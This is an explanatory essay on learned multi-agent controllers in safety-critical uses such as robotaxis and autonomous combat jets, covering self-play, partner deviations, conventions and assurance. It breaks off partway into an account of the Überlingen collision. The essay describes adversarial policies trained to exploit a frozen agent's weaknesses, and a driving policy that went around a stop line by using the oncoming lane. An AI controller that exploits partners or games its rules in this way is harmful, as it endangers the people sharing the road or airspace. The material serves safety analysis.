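# Learned multi-agent controllers in safety-critical systems: unexpected partner behaviour, its consequences and how safety is assured

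## Learned controllers that share a task, and the ways a partner can surprise them

A learned multi-agent controller is software that operates a machine among other decision-makers and learned its behaviour through training. Older controllers follow rules written by engineers. The machine may be a car, an aircraft, a robot or a device on the electricity grid. The other decision-makers are called its partners, even if they want different outcomes, and can be people, other companies' machines or copies of the same software. The controller's performance depends on what its partners do.

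Two driverless cars meet in a narrow street with parked vehicles on both sides and one gap to pull into. However well one car drives, the outcome also depends on the other. If one pulls in and the other drives on, both are through in seconds. If both wait, they block the street, and if both drive on, they end up nose to nose or collide.

Each car's controller is an agent, meaning something that observes and acts. Its observation is what the cameras and other sensors deliver at a given moment, such as the position and speed of the oncoming car. Its policy is the mapping from observations to actions, nowadays usually a neural network. During training, each step is scored with a number called a reward, which is slightly positive for progress and heavily negative for contact. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and collects rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that the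 agent earns more reward over time. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains that nobody supplies the right action in advance, so the agent has to find it by trial and error. Because these machines can kill, the agent has to make most of its errors in a simulator.

### The formal setting

The standard model is the Markov game, which Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019) describe in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In state $s$, each of $N$ agents picks an action $a^i$, and together these form the joint action $(a^1,\dots,a^N)$. The system then moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a^1,\dots,a^N)$, which depends on every agent's action. Agent $i$ receives a reward $R^i$, which may be its own or the same for everyone, and tries to maximise the expected sum $\sum_t \gamma^t R^i_t$. The discount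 factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Agents seldom see the whole state. A car's controller, for example, can measure another car's speed but has to infer its plan. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) therefore model the problem so that each agent gets only a partial observation, acts on its past observations and actions, and shares one reward with the team.

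Now hold the partners' policies fixed. Write $-i$ for everyone except agent $i$, and average over what the partners will do:

$$P_i(s' \mid s, a^i) = \sum_{a^{-i}} \pi^{-i}(a^{-i} \mid s)\; P(s' \mid s, a^i, a^{-i})$$

The left-hand side contains only agent $i$'s action, so it has the form of an ordinary single-agent problem whose dynamics include the partners' policies $\pi^{-i}$. This also works for a partner with memory if the state includes that memory. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) use this reduction to attack a policy. They freeze the policy, treat it as part of the environment, and use standard reinforcement learning to find a way to beat it. For a learned driving controller, $P_i$ likewise includes the oncoming driver along with the road surface and the brakes, so a change of driver is a change of environment even if the road, the car and the sensors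 stay the same.

An invented example shows how sharp the effect can be. Suppose a controller scores 1 for getting through first, 0 for waiting and −100 for a collision, and the oncoming car drives on with probability $q$. Driving on then scores $(1-q) - 100q = 1 - 101q$ on average, which is better than waiting only if $q$ is below 1 in 101. If the controller trained with cars that always gave way, it correctly learned to drive on. If it then meets cars that drive on one time in twenty, the same choice loses about 4 points per meeting on average.

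If a controller's partners are still learning, its environment keeps changing. Zhang and colleagues call such an environment non-stationary and note that this undermines most of the theory developed for single agents. Gleave and colleagues observe that standard practice in safety-critical systems is to validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. But after deployment, other companies still update their software and people still change their habits, so a frozen controller's environment can drift away from the one the engineers validated it against. Research has been slow to address this problem. Yuan and colleagues found that work on cooperative agents had mainly stayed in simple, closed settings, where the important factors do not change.

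The effect a partner's change can have also depends on how far the agents' interests align. In a cooperative setting, such as the traffic signals of one city, all agents have the same reward. In a competitive setting, such as a dogfight, one side's gain is the other's loss. Driving is mixed, since drivers compete to go first but all want to avoid a crash.

Much of the theory aims at a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. In a two-player competitive game, this protects the controller. An opponent who departs from the equilibrium cannot gain, and since one player's gain is the other's loss, the controller cannot lose. In a cooperative game there is no such protection, because a partner who departs from the equilibrium cannot raise the shared reward and may lower it. In mixed games, there is no general guarantee that a departure will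 help or harm the controller. Gleave and colleagues chose competitive games for their experiments partly for this reason, remarking that in a collaborative game such as driving even the optimal policy may be exploitable.

### Five kinds of partner deviation

A partner deviation is partner behaviour outside what the controller was trained on or what its designers assumed. There are at least five kinds, which differ in their causes and, more importantly, in what would protect against them.

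The simplest way a partner can surprise a controller is by breaking down. An oncoming car might stall halfway into a gap, or a drone in a search team might lose a motor. The partner then stops responding, but the controller may keep choosing actions that only make sense if the partner does its share. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes such malfunctions as critical in practice and underexplored in theory.

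A partner can also work correctly but follow a different convention, meaning another of several equally good ways to coordinate. Suppose that when two cars meet on a narrow street, one company's cars follow the rule that the car nearer the gap pulls in, and another's follow the rule that the car heading downhill does. Each rule works within its own fleet. When cars from different fleets meet, both may give way or neither may, depending on the street, even though neither company's engineers made a mistake.

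Human partners improvise, as when a driver flashes the headlights, mounts the pavement to make room, or gets out to direct traffic. Such behaviour is often helpful, and another person would easily understand it, but it is difficult for a controller because it may resemble nothing in the training data. People also make it harder by adapting to the machine. A driver who has noticed that driverless cars always yield, for example, has a reason to stop yielding.

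A malicious partner differs from all of these in that its behaviour targets the controller's weak point. In one of the simulated games that Gleave and colleagues studied, a humanoid robot has to run past a blocker. A normally trained blocker won 47 percent of the time. One trained purely to defeat that particular runner won 86 percent of the time by lying on the ground in contorted positions that disrupted the runner's policy. A blocker that did nothing at all won less than 1 percent of the time. Good results against broken partners are therefore weak evidence of how a controller will handle hostile ones.

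The last kind involves many copies of the same controller that err together. Suppose a controller misjudges a certain sort of gap one time in a hundred. Two cars with independently developed software would both misjudge it about one time in ten thousand. Two copies of the same software, processing the same scene in the same way, can both misjudge it one time in a hundred, because whatever misleads one misleads the other. Each copy then deviates just when the other most depends on it. In a large fleet, the same flaw can cause errors on many streets in one afternoon.

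Training controllers against one kind of disturbance may not protect them against others. Li and colleagues tested a similar question in 82,620 simulated experiments, in which they disturbed the agents' observations, their actions or the environment, and found that protection did not carry over reliably. For example, policies that withstood noise in every agent's actions could still fail when a single agent's observations were noisy. The disturbances to actions were also fairly gentle. A single disturbed agent followed the faulty policy with a weight of 20 percent and its normal policy otherwise, whereas a stalled car follows the faulty policy all the time. The study also distinguishes robustness, which means maintaining performance during a disturbance, from resilience, which means recovering afterwards, and a team of controllers can have either without the other.

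### Safety-critical use and assurance

A use is safety-critical if a failure can kill or injure people or do severe damage. The term describes the use, not the algorithm. A policy that blocks a doorway in a video game loses a few points, while the same mistake in front of an ambulance may kill someone. Average performance is not enough to judge a controller in a safety-critical use. Training maximises an average, and a controller that gets 99.9 percent of narrow-street meetings right would look excellent on most benchmarks. But a fleet with ten thousand such meetings a day would get ten of them wrong, and the average does not show whether those ten end in a delay or a collision.

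Assurance is the evidence and argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a controller that works alongside others, the stated use has to include those partners. An engineer might claim that a car will never hit oncoming traffic in a narrow street provided that the other vehicle stays below 30 km/h and does not accelerate once the car has entered the gap. This condition is a partner assumption, the limit on partner behaviour within which the claim holds. If a partner goes beyond that limit, the evidence does not support the claim, however much evidence there is.

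In flight tests, software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. *Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, one of the companies that supplied the software, describes two sorts of criteria. The performance targets were a kill rate above 90 percent when attacking and fewer than 10 percent deaths when defending. The safety limits ended an engagement if the jet flew below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. The software can respect the altitude limit whatever the other pilot does, but separation depends on both aircraft, so any claim about it must rest on an assumption about how the other pilot flies. The company tested the software in simulation, then with real aircraft hardware, and then in supervised flight, where pilots found a new problem, that the software closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. Engineers then added a limit on closing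 speed, scaled to distance, to the training.

### Where such controllers stand in late 2026

Public evidence about deployed systems is uneven. Each sector needs separate answers on whether the controller is learned, whether it was trained jointly with other controllers, and whether outsiders can tell.

Driverless cars carry passengers on public streets, and neural networks do much of the work of perceiving other road users and predicting their movements. Companies differ in how far a learned policy also decides who goes first at a gap. Their public accounts do not make clear whether the deployed versions were trained jointly with other learning drivers.

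The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside piloted fighters. Two types are in testing. General Atomics' YFQ-42A has flown with Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software, and Anduril's YFQ-44A has flown with both Shield AI's Hivemind and Anduril's own Lattice (The Aviationist, *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs*, 2026). In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot took control of a YFQ-44A in flight (D'Urso, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, 2026). On October 26, a date given by Shield AI, Hivemind flew several of the jets in formation (Comoglio, *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*, 2026). It was the first time these aircraft had flown as a group under Hivemind, and they also carried out air-combat tactics beyond visual range (Stassis, *First-ever Collaborative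 Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, 2026).

None of this establishes that a jointly trained policy flew the formation. For the earlier X-62A dogfights, Shield AI did use reinforcement learning. Its agents fought millions of simulated fights a day against a league of increasingly strong opponents, so they trained with other agents, but as rivals. The account of that training lists coordination between several aircraft as a future application. When Shield AI (2026) announced its production contract for the programme in June, it promised behaviours for multiple autonomous aircraft under human supervision but did not mention a training method. *Beyond the Airframe* (Bradley, 2026), an essay by a former F-16 pilot now at the company, distinguishes the software that keeps a jet stable from the software that makes tactical decisions, but does not mention a training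 method either. Hivemind may well contain learned parts, but the public does not know which ones, or whether they were trained together.

The programme could also produce a clash of conventions. The Air Force buys the tactical software separately from the aircraft and requires it to fit a common government architecture, so that programs from different companies can run on the same jets. That common architecture does not guarantee that two companies' programs would resolve a crossing of flight paths in the same way.

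Drone swarms are a similar case on a smaller scale. In August Shield AI (2026) and a Taiwanese state institute announced that Hivemind had coordinated three drones in a wide-area search. Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma* describes a flight in which drones from two manufacturers operated together and adapted to new mission instructions on the way. Both demonstrations show coordination, but it is not publicly established that joint training produced it. In research, by contrast, Li and colleagues tested quadrotor teams whose learned controllers were trained jointly, in a simulator from which policies can transfer to physical drones.

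Nearly everything about how grid and traffic-signal controllers are trained is public, and nearly all of the results come from simulation. In voltage control, several agents adjust devices across a network to keep the voltage within limits. In signal control, each junction can be an agent. Yuan and colleagues report that jointly trained agents have outperformed traditional methods at voltage control. Li and colleagues class both tasks as "real-world" environments because the data come from an actual power grid and actual traffic. But the agents' partners exist only in the simulator and deviate only in the ways the experimenters programmed.

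## How training together makes a controller depend on its partners

To train a driving controller among other cars, engineers need a way to drive those cars. Recorded traffic does not react to the controller, and hand-written drivers are crude. Engineers therefore usually use self-play, in which copies or earlier versions of the controller drive the other cars. The copies react, take almost no extra effort to create, and improve at the same pace as the controller.

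Self-play produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. In these competitive games, an equilibrium policy limits how badly an agent can do against an unfamiliar opponent, but it gives no such guarantee in driving. The expected total reward is $J(\pi,\sigma)$ when one agent follows policy $\pi$ and its partner follows $\sigma$. In a task with a shared reward, self-play searches for the $\pi$ that maximises $J(\pi,\pi)$. On the road, the controller's expected reward is $J(\pi,\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the policy of a person or another company's software, and self-play never evaluates $\pi$ with that partner.

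### How reward turns into reliance

At the start of training, the policy acts at random and the cars crash constantly. Suppose that, by chance, the copies brake a little more readily for a car that noses out from the right. Nosing out from the right then earns more reward, so the policy does it more often. Braking for such cars then earns more reward too, because failing to brake means a crash. The two habits strengthen each other until every car has both. A manoeuvre earns the same reward whether it is good driving or merely suits the way these particular partners drive.

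Training also removes safety margins that are never needed with these partners. In an invented example, the reward is 1 for arriving and −1 for a collision, and rewards lose 1 percent of their value every tenth of a second. A car that waits one second to see whether the oncoming car really brakes loses $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 0.096. If the oncoming car fails to brake with probability $p$, the average reward for going at once is $(1-p) - p = 1 - 2p$, which is better than waiting when $p$ is below about 0.048. Copies that always brake have a $p$ of zero, so waiting only lowers the reward and the policy learns not to wait.

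Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, observed this kind of haste. Their reward was also 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. A policy trained purely by self-play took 3.8 seconds on average to finish a drive, while a version they kept close to human driving took 6.4 seconds. In one example, the pure self-play car drives through a narrow gap, while the other version waits for traffic to pass.

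Finally, training leaves behaviour undefined in situations that never come up. With the partners held fixed, the standard formula for improving a policy with parameters $\theta$ is

$$\nabla_\theta J \;\propto\; \sum_{o} \rho(o) \sum_{a} Q(o,a)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$$

Here $\rho(o)$ measures how often the agent meets observation $o$, and $Q(o,a)$ is the reward it can expect after taking action $a$ there. If the partners never do anything during training that leads to $o$, $\rho(o)$ is zero and the term vanishes. The network will still output some action if $o$ occurs after deployment, but that action results from what it learned from other observations.

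In an earlier paper from the same group, *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained simulated cars that reached 99.8 percent of their goals in street scenes they had not seen in training. Fewer than 2 percent of the training goals had required a U-turn or driving backwards. When the researchers moved the goals behind the cars in 13 scenes, the success rate fell to 53.5 percent. Fifteen minutes of extra training on those scenes raised it to 100 percent, so the network could learn these manoeuvres but had had little occasion to do so. The experiment changed only the position of goals, but a controller can also fail with an unfamiliar partner because it has had little practice with that partner's behaviour.

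An agent trained with a partner may not take over the partner's share of the task when the partner breaks down. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) showed this in a small experiment in *Coach-Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents*. They put two agents on a ten-by-ten grid with two buttons. The agents lost 1 point per step and gained 5 for each button touched, and the game ended after 20 steps or once both buttons had been touched. After two million training steps with a standard algorithm for cooperative agents, each agent went straight to the button nearer to it. The researchers then froze one agent in place. The other took the shortest path to its own button and then, in their words, "only wanders meaninglessly".

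Each agent could observe only its own position, so the healthy one could not see that its partner had stopped. It could have inferred this because a game with a working partner would already have ended, but training had not rewarded acting on that clue. Zhao and colleagues blame excessive reliance on cooperation, and agents that had met crashed partners in training did go on to the second button. This is a toy game with fixed starting positions. In the combat game StarCraft II, the same researchers illustrate a further effect, in which a healthy unit stops acting sensibly after a unit beside it starts to act at random.

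### Conventions between strangers

This reliance can fail even when the partner is working properly. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) studies working agents from separate training runs that meet for the first time. Its simplest example is a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. They receive a reward only if they pull the same lever. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

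In self-play both players train in the same run, so they can settle on any of the nine levers and score 1 every time. The lever they settle on depends on the random numbers at the start of the run. Another team that runs the same algorithm will also score 1 every time, probably with a different lever. When agents from the two teams meet, they match about one time in nine and average 0.11. They would score 0.9 every time if both chose the tenth lever, but self-play never selects it because, within one training run, it scores 0.1 less than agreeing on any of the other nine.

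The researchers' alternative, called other-play, randomly relabels the interchangeable options for the partner during training:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi, \phi(\pi))\big]$$

Each $\phi$ shuffles the nine equal levers and leaves the tenth alone. If a policy pulls the tenth lever with probability $x$ and one of the others the rest of the time, it scores $0.9x^2 + (1-x)^2/9$ on average. The score is highest at $x=1$, where the policy always pulls the tenth lever and scores 0.9, compared with 0.11 at $x=0$. To use the method, designers need to know in advance which options are interchangeable, and its guarantee assumes that the partner's designers used it too. It would handle the choice between driving on the left and on the right. The two rules for a narrow street in the previous section, where one fleet decides which vehicle gives way by distance to the gap and the other by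 slope, are not relabellings of each other, so knowing the symmetries would not settle which to use.

Controllers can also learn conflicting conventions from text rather than from each other. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, fine-tuned two language models on the driving rules of different countries and had them drive in the same simulated scene as an ambulance. The models blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 runs. A language model is a poor stand-in for the policy that steers a real car, and 40 simulated runs cannot establish an accident rate for real streets. The experiment does illustrate that conventions can clash without joint training when each controller has learned a different way of making room.

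### Gigaflow and the case for robustness

The best evidence that self-play can overcome these problems comes from Gigaflow, a simulator built at Apple. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) used it to train one policy for every road user, including cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. Gigaflow ran 38,400 simulated worlds at once, each with up to 150 agents, on distorted versions of eight maps. A full run covered 1.6 billion km, took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors, and used no human driving data.

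The agents shared a network, but each received its own random weights for the parts of its reward, such as reaching the goal, avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane and obeying red lights. The network took these weights as an input, so one policy could learn many driving styles. Some agents became cautious, others tended to run red lights, and a rare few were willing to drive against the traffic. Agents could not observe each other's weights or goals. In the invented example above, this variety keeps $p$ away from zero. The oncoming driver might care little about collisions, so the policy has a reason to keep some margin.

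In simulation the trained policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. It also beat the best specialised systems on three public driving benchmarks, without training on any of them. On Waymax, a simulator that starts from recordings of real traffic, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. After reviewing these, the researchers judged that five were avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, the scene began with a collision already under way or a rule-based car swerved into the policy's car.

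The 3 million km figure comes from a test in which the policy drove among copies of itself. The Waymax result allows a rough comparison. Each scenario covers less than 100 metres, so together they cover at most about 4,400 km. Five avoidable at-fault collisions in that distance is one per 900 km or less. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the recordings contain perception errors and some of the rule-based cars behaved aggressively. Still, they differ by a factor of more than 3,000, so the larger figure cannot serve as an estimate of the policy's safety among drivers it did not train with.

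Later work has extended self-play to camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) first trains a teacher that receives exact positions, then trains a student to drive from pixels, and reports that the student's behaviour transfers to real-world observations. This makes self-play more practical for real vehicles but does not change who the training partners are.

### The Tartu replication

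*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, August 2026) describes an attempt at the University of Tartu in Estonia to reproduce Gigaflow, with the aim of using the result on a real car in the city. The researchers trained on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes. Each episode placed 32 agents in an area 200 metres square, along with parked vehicles and pedestrians on fixed paths. As in Gigaflow, the agents had random reward weights. The researchers trained two networks for eight to ten days each. The first, a Transformer, accumulated 57 years of driving, and the second, which had a simpler design, accumulated 630 years.

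Both did much worse than Gigaflow on Longest6, a set of long routes in the CARLA simulator, scoring 23 and 18 out of 100 against Gigaflow's 92. Much of the gap comes from differences unrelated to partners. The networks were about a tenth of Gigaflow's size, and Gigaflow had trained on CARLA's maps. Many of the red-light violations came from a difference between the training rule and the benchmark's rule, and in some the car drove around the stop line at a red light by using the oncoming lane. The Transformer collided with other vehicles and pedestrians roughly as often as Gigaflow did.

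Some failures do seem to result from the partners' behaviour. In CARLA, the policy sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was coming the other way. Both cars braked in time, but then neither did anything to end the narrow-street standoff described in the previous section. Such standoffs, together with tight turns in which the car stopped for no good reason, blocked the policy's car in 17 percent of scenarios. A copy of the policy in the oncoming car might well have backed down or squeezed past, but CARLA's scripted driver did neither.

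The researchers set no penalty for crossing a stop line, because most stop lines on their map are really yield lines. They watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations. In 62 percent, the car had no other vehicle to deal with. In 24 percent, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14 percent, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. So the policy had learned to yield to cars and ignore signs, which is sensible if the other cars do the same.

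A further test supports this. The researchers set up 63 encounters at junctions and roundabouts in which two cars would collide if both kept their speed. One was on the main road and the other faced a stop line. Copies of the policy drove both cars without any collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 percent of cases. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, the outcome changed in only one encounter. The copies evidently settled who went first with almost no use of the road markings. A human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait, but the policy might drive that car as though the human would slow down.

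Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies rely too heavily on the cooperation of other vehicles. In 49 percent of collisions during training, at least one of the two cars had a collision penalty in the bottom tenth of the range, whereas random pairing would produce such a pair only about 19 percent of the time. The other car's penalty made little difference, which suggests that a careful driver could do only a limited amount to prevent a collision with a careless one.

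### Tying self-play to human driving

If the trouble is that self-play settles on conventions people do not share, one remedy is to pull the policy towards human conventions while it trains. The common method adds a penalty for driving unlike a reference model of human drivers:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{o}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\tau(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o))\big]$$

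$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, $\tau$ is the reference model, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$. The divergence is zero when the policy and the reference model give every action the same probability, and it grows as they differ. It is averaged over situations that the policy itself reaches, so the reference model also guides the policy in scenes that no human recording contains.

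Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACER*, used a variant of this with a large reference model trained on recorded human driving. Their realism score, which measures how closely simulated traffic resembles recordings, rose from 0.710 for plain self-play to 0.741. The closest simulated path came within 4.1 metres of the recorded one on average, down from 12.7. The resulting policy was about fifty times smaller than the leading imitation model and ran about ten times faster. The researchers also point out that a car scored lower for driving safely straight on where the recorded driver had turned into a car park. Resemblance to recorded traffic is therefore not a measure of safety, and a recording cannot show how people would respond to the controller.

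Cornelisse and colleagues asked how little human data would be enough. They trained a reference model on as little as ten minutes of driving from Waymo's public recordings, froze it, and ran self-play for 20 billion steps, or about 60 years of driving. They then tested each policy on 10,000 unseen scenes, once among copies of itself and once among replayed human drivers. The table gives the percentage of scenes with each kind of failure. The last row shows an imitation model trained on 52 days of recordings without self-play.

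| Training | Collisions among copies | Collisions among replayed humans | At-fault collisions among replayed humans | Left the road among replayed humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 1.0 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Self-play with 30 minutes of human data | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Self-play with 3 hours of human data | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Imitation of 52 days of human data | 6.1 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

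Adding half an hour of human driving data to self-play training cut at-fault collisions by two thirds and made the remaining ones milder. The share that changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph, a level at which the risk of serious injury rises substantially, fell from 23.3 percent to 2.0 percent. However, the cars left the road about twice as often, and in the 200 hardest interactive scenes the policies trained with human data still caused collisions 2.1 to 2.8 percent of the time.

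The imitation model has the opposite weakness to self-play, since it collides more often among copies of itself than among the recorded drivers it learned from. A policy trained by reinforcement learning directly against the replayed drivers showed the same pattern, causing collisions in 0.2 to 0.3 percent of scenes with those drivers but in 0.8 to 1.2 percent among its own copies. A controller therefore does best with the kind of partner it trained with, whether or not it was trained by self-play.

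### Robustness, or competence among its own kind

These results may show that self-play with sufficiently varied agents produces drivers that can cope with almost anyone. But the drivers may be excellent only with agents like themselves, in which case the impressive numbers mostly measure how well they drive with each other.

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) tested the second reading directly in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*. They trained self-play policies for 100 billion steps and checked them during training, both among other self-play cars and among cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple set of rules for keeping a lane and a safe distance. The policies caused almost no collisions among other self-play cars, but the rate was about ten times higher among the rule-following cars and did not steadily improve with training. A more elaborate reward widened the gap.

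Those policies had no random driving styles. The same researchers credit Gigaflow's random reward weights with narrowing the gap and call the method highly effective but resource-intensive. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) also used no human demonstrations, and its policy took first place on two planning benchmarks, one built around rare and difficult interactions. Its training streets were filled with rule-based drivers, crashed vehicles and jaywalkers, and it deliberately broke the symmetry between copies of the policy. Its success therefore supports training among varied partners, which a later section discusses, more than it supports self-play as such.

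Training with random driving styles does not remove every weakness either. In *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy this way for 100 billion steps and tested it on 1,000 interactive scenes with eight kinds of traffic. The policy ran out of time in 23.1 percent of cases, usually because it kept yielding or got stuck in a deadlock. Another billion steps of ordinary self-play fixed only 4.9 percent of these timeouts.

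The alternative, CounterPlay, goes back to a moment before the failure and lets the policy retry in five driving styles, from cautious to aggressive. It keeps a retry only if the car reaches its goal without causing new trouble for any other vehicle or bringing trouble on sooner, and if the retry succeeds again with different random numbers. The policy then learns to imitate the successful retry while driving in its normal style. With the same extra billion steps, this fixed 45.9 percent of the timeouts. The largest gains came in traffic that drove differently from the policy, even though the retries took place among copies of it. So part of the policy's apparent difficulty with unfamiliar drivers was a failure to act decisively, which it could learn to correct by practising only with copies of itself.

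Their scores also complicate the second reading, because a low score among unfamiliar partners is not always due to the unfamiliarity. Before the extra training, the policy scored 49.0 out of 100 among the rule-following cars, 49.4 among cautious versions of itself and 68.5 among aggressive versions. The score mainly reflects whether the car reaches its goal, and slow traffic makes that harder whichever policy drives the other cars.

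The evidence favours the second reading for plain self-play and a limited form of the first for self-play with varied agents. Driving farther among near-identical copies does not prepare a policy for unfamiliar partners, but training with varied agents does help, within the range of behaviour they cover. How well this carries over to people is still unknown, because the human drivers in these tests were recordings or rule-based cars on recorded paths, which could not adapt to take advantage of a controller that always gives way.

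## How one partner's deviation turns into an accident

In the simulated tests above, a controller that misjudged a partner lost points. The argument that the same weakness could be catastrophic outside a simulator has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A learned controller's competence is conditional on its partners.
2. After deployment, the controller meets partners it did not train with.
3. In a tightly coupled physical system, where one machine's error reaches another before anyone can correct it, a failure costs far more than the reward that caution would have given up.
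4. So the controller's average performance says little about whether it is safe.

The previous section gave strong evidence for conditional competence, at least for plain self-play. But every driver's competence is conditional to some degree; someone who learned to drive in Oslo will drive worse in Cairo, mostly by hesitating. Safety depends on how far performance falls with an unfamiliar partner, and on whether the controller then waits or crashes. The policy that Wei and colleagues tested often failed by yielding until time ran out, which would cause more annoyance than danger on a real street.

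Austin, Texas, shows how quickly partners can change after deployment. Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo has sold driverless rides there since March 2025 and runs about 250 cars, according to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 in *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026). Amazon's Zoox added cars in March 2026. On 3 September Tesla sent out dozens of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or brake pedal, as the Associated Press noted beside a photograph by Gay (2026), *Tesla Cybercab*. Alvarez (2026) reported in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* that Tesla had registered more than 1,000 robotaxis in Texas by late October. Herger (2026) observes in the blog post *First Robotaxi Triell* that cars trained to cope with human drivers now also meet other robotaxis, whose behaviour is erratic in a different way.

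Companies can narrow this gap by testing on the streets where they will operate and continuing to update their software. A Waymo in Austin meets mostly human drivers, as it did in testing. The second premise is true of every deployed controller, but it therefore matters most when a new kind of partner arrives faster than engineers can gain experience with it.

### The price of relying on a partner

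The third premise is a claim about costs, and a small invented example makes it precise. Suppose that a controller saves 2 seconds per meeting by relying on the other car to yield, and that a crash costs the equivalent of 1,000,000 seconds. If the other car fails to yield with probability $p$, and every such failure ends in a crash, relying pays on average only when

$$2(1-p) > 1{,}000{,}000\,p, \qquad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{2}{1{,}000{,}002} \approx 0.000002$$

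Reliance therefore pays only if the partner fails to yield less than twice in a million meetings.

Now suppose that the real failure rate is ten in a million. Each meeting then loses an average of 10 seconds to crashes and gains 2, so relying on the partner is a bad policy. But a test of 10,000 meetings has a $0.99999^{10{,}000}$, or about 90 percent, chance of including no failures. In that case, the measured average would be a saving of 2 seconds per meeting, when the true average is a loss of 8 seconds.

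More self-play would not correct the error, because the controller would keep meeting copies of itself that always yield. Self-play may never include the kind of failure that makes relying on a partner deadly after deployment.

Training rewards also tend to understate how bad a crash is. The break-even rate in the previous section's example, about 48 failures in a thousand, is some 24,000 times two in a million. Engineers could raise the penalty, but an untrained policy crashes constantly, so with a very large penalty it is likely to learn first to stay parked.

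The figure of 1,000,000 seconds is also questionable, since it is less than twelve days, a modest loss for a serious injury. If someone with forty years left died, the loss would be about 1.26 billion seconds, and the break-even rate would fall to roughly 1.6 in a billion. For a dented bumper that takes two hours to deal with, the rate would rise to about one in 3,600. The premise is plainly true of fatal crashes but much weaker for bumps in a car park.

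A deviation's outcome also depends on whether the controller can recover. Suppose that when the partner fails to yield, the controller notices and stops safely 99.9 percent of the time. Only one failure in a thousand then ends in a crash, and the break-even rate rises from two in a million to two in a thousand. In a tightly coupled system, recovery is unlikely because there is too little time or space between the deviation and the impact.

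Speed has a large effect on that chance. Suppose two cars approach each other in one lane, each at 30 km/h, and one keeps coming. If the other takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it stops in about 1.9 seconds. It travels 10 metres in that time and the oncoming car travels 16, so the cars must be at least 26 metres apart when the braking car detects the problem. At 60 km/h, the required distance is 86 metres. Even then, the controller has only stopped its own car, and the other driver still has to stop or steer away.

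### The Überlingen collision

The clearest case of a coordination scheme failing because one partner did not follow it comes from aviation. Engineers wrote every rule in the software, so it was not a learned system, and human pilots decided whether to obey it.

Late in the evening of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were flying at 36,000 feet on courses that crossed near Überlingen, a town in southern Germany. The Tupolev was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, including 46 schoolchildren. The Boeing was flying from Bergamo to Brussels with a crew of two. Both aircraft had a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which works independently of air traffic control.

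A TCAS unit sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply. It estimates their distance, direction and height from the replies and projects their movement forward. If it predicts that an aircraft will come dangerously close, a recorded voice tells the crew to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange messages first, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". This is in effect a convention for that one encounter, and it works if both crews follow it.

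At the control centre in Zürich, one controller was handling two workstations while a colleague rested. Technicians had taken the main radar processing system and the telephone lines out of service for maintenance. The controller did not know that they had also switched off a visual warning, which would have appeared about two minutes before the collision.

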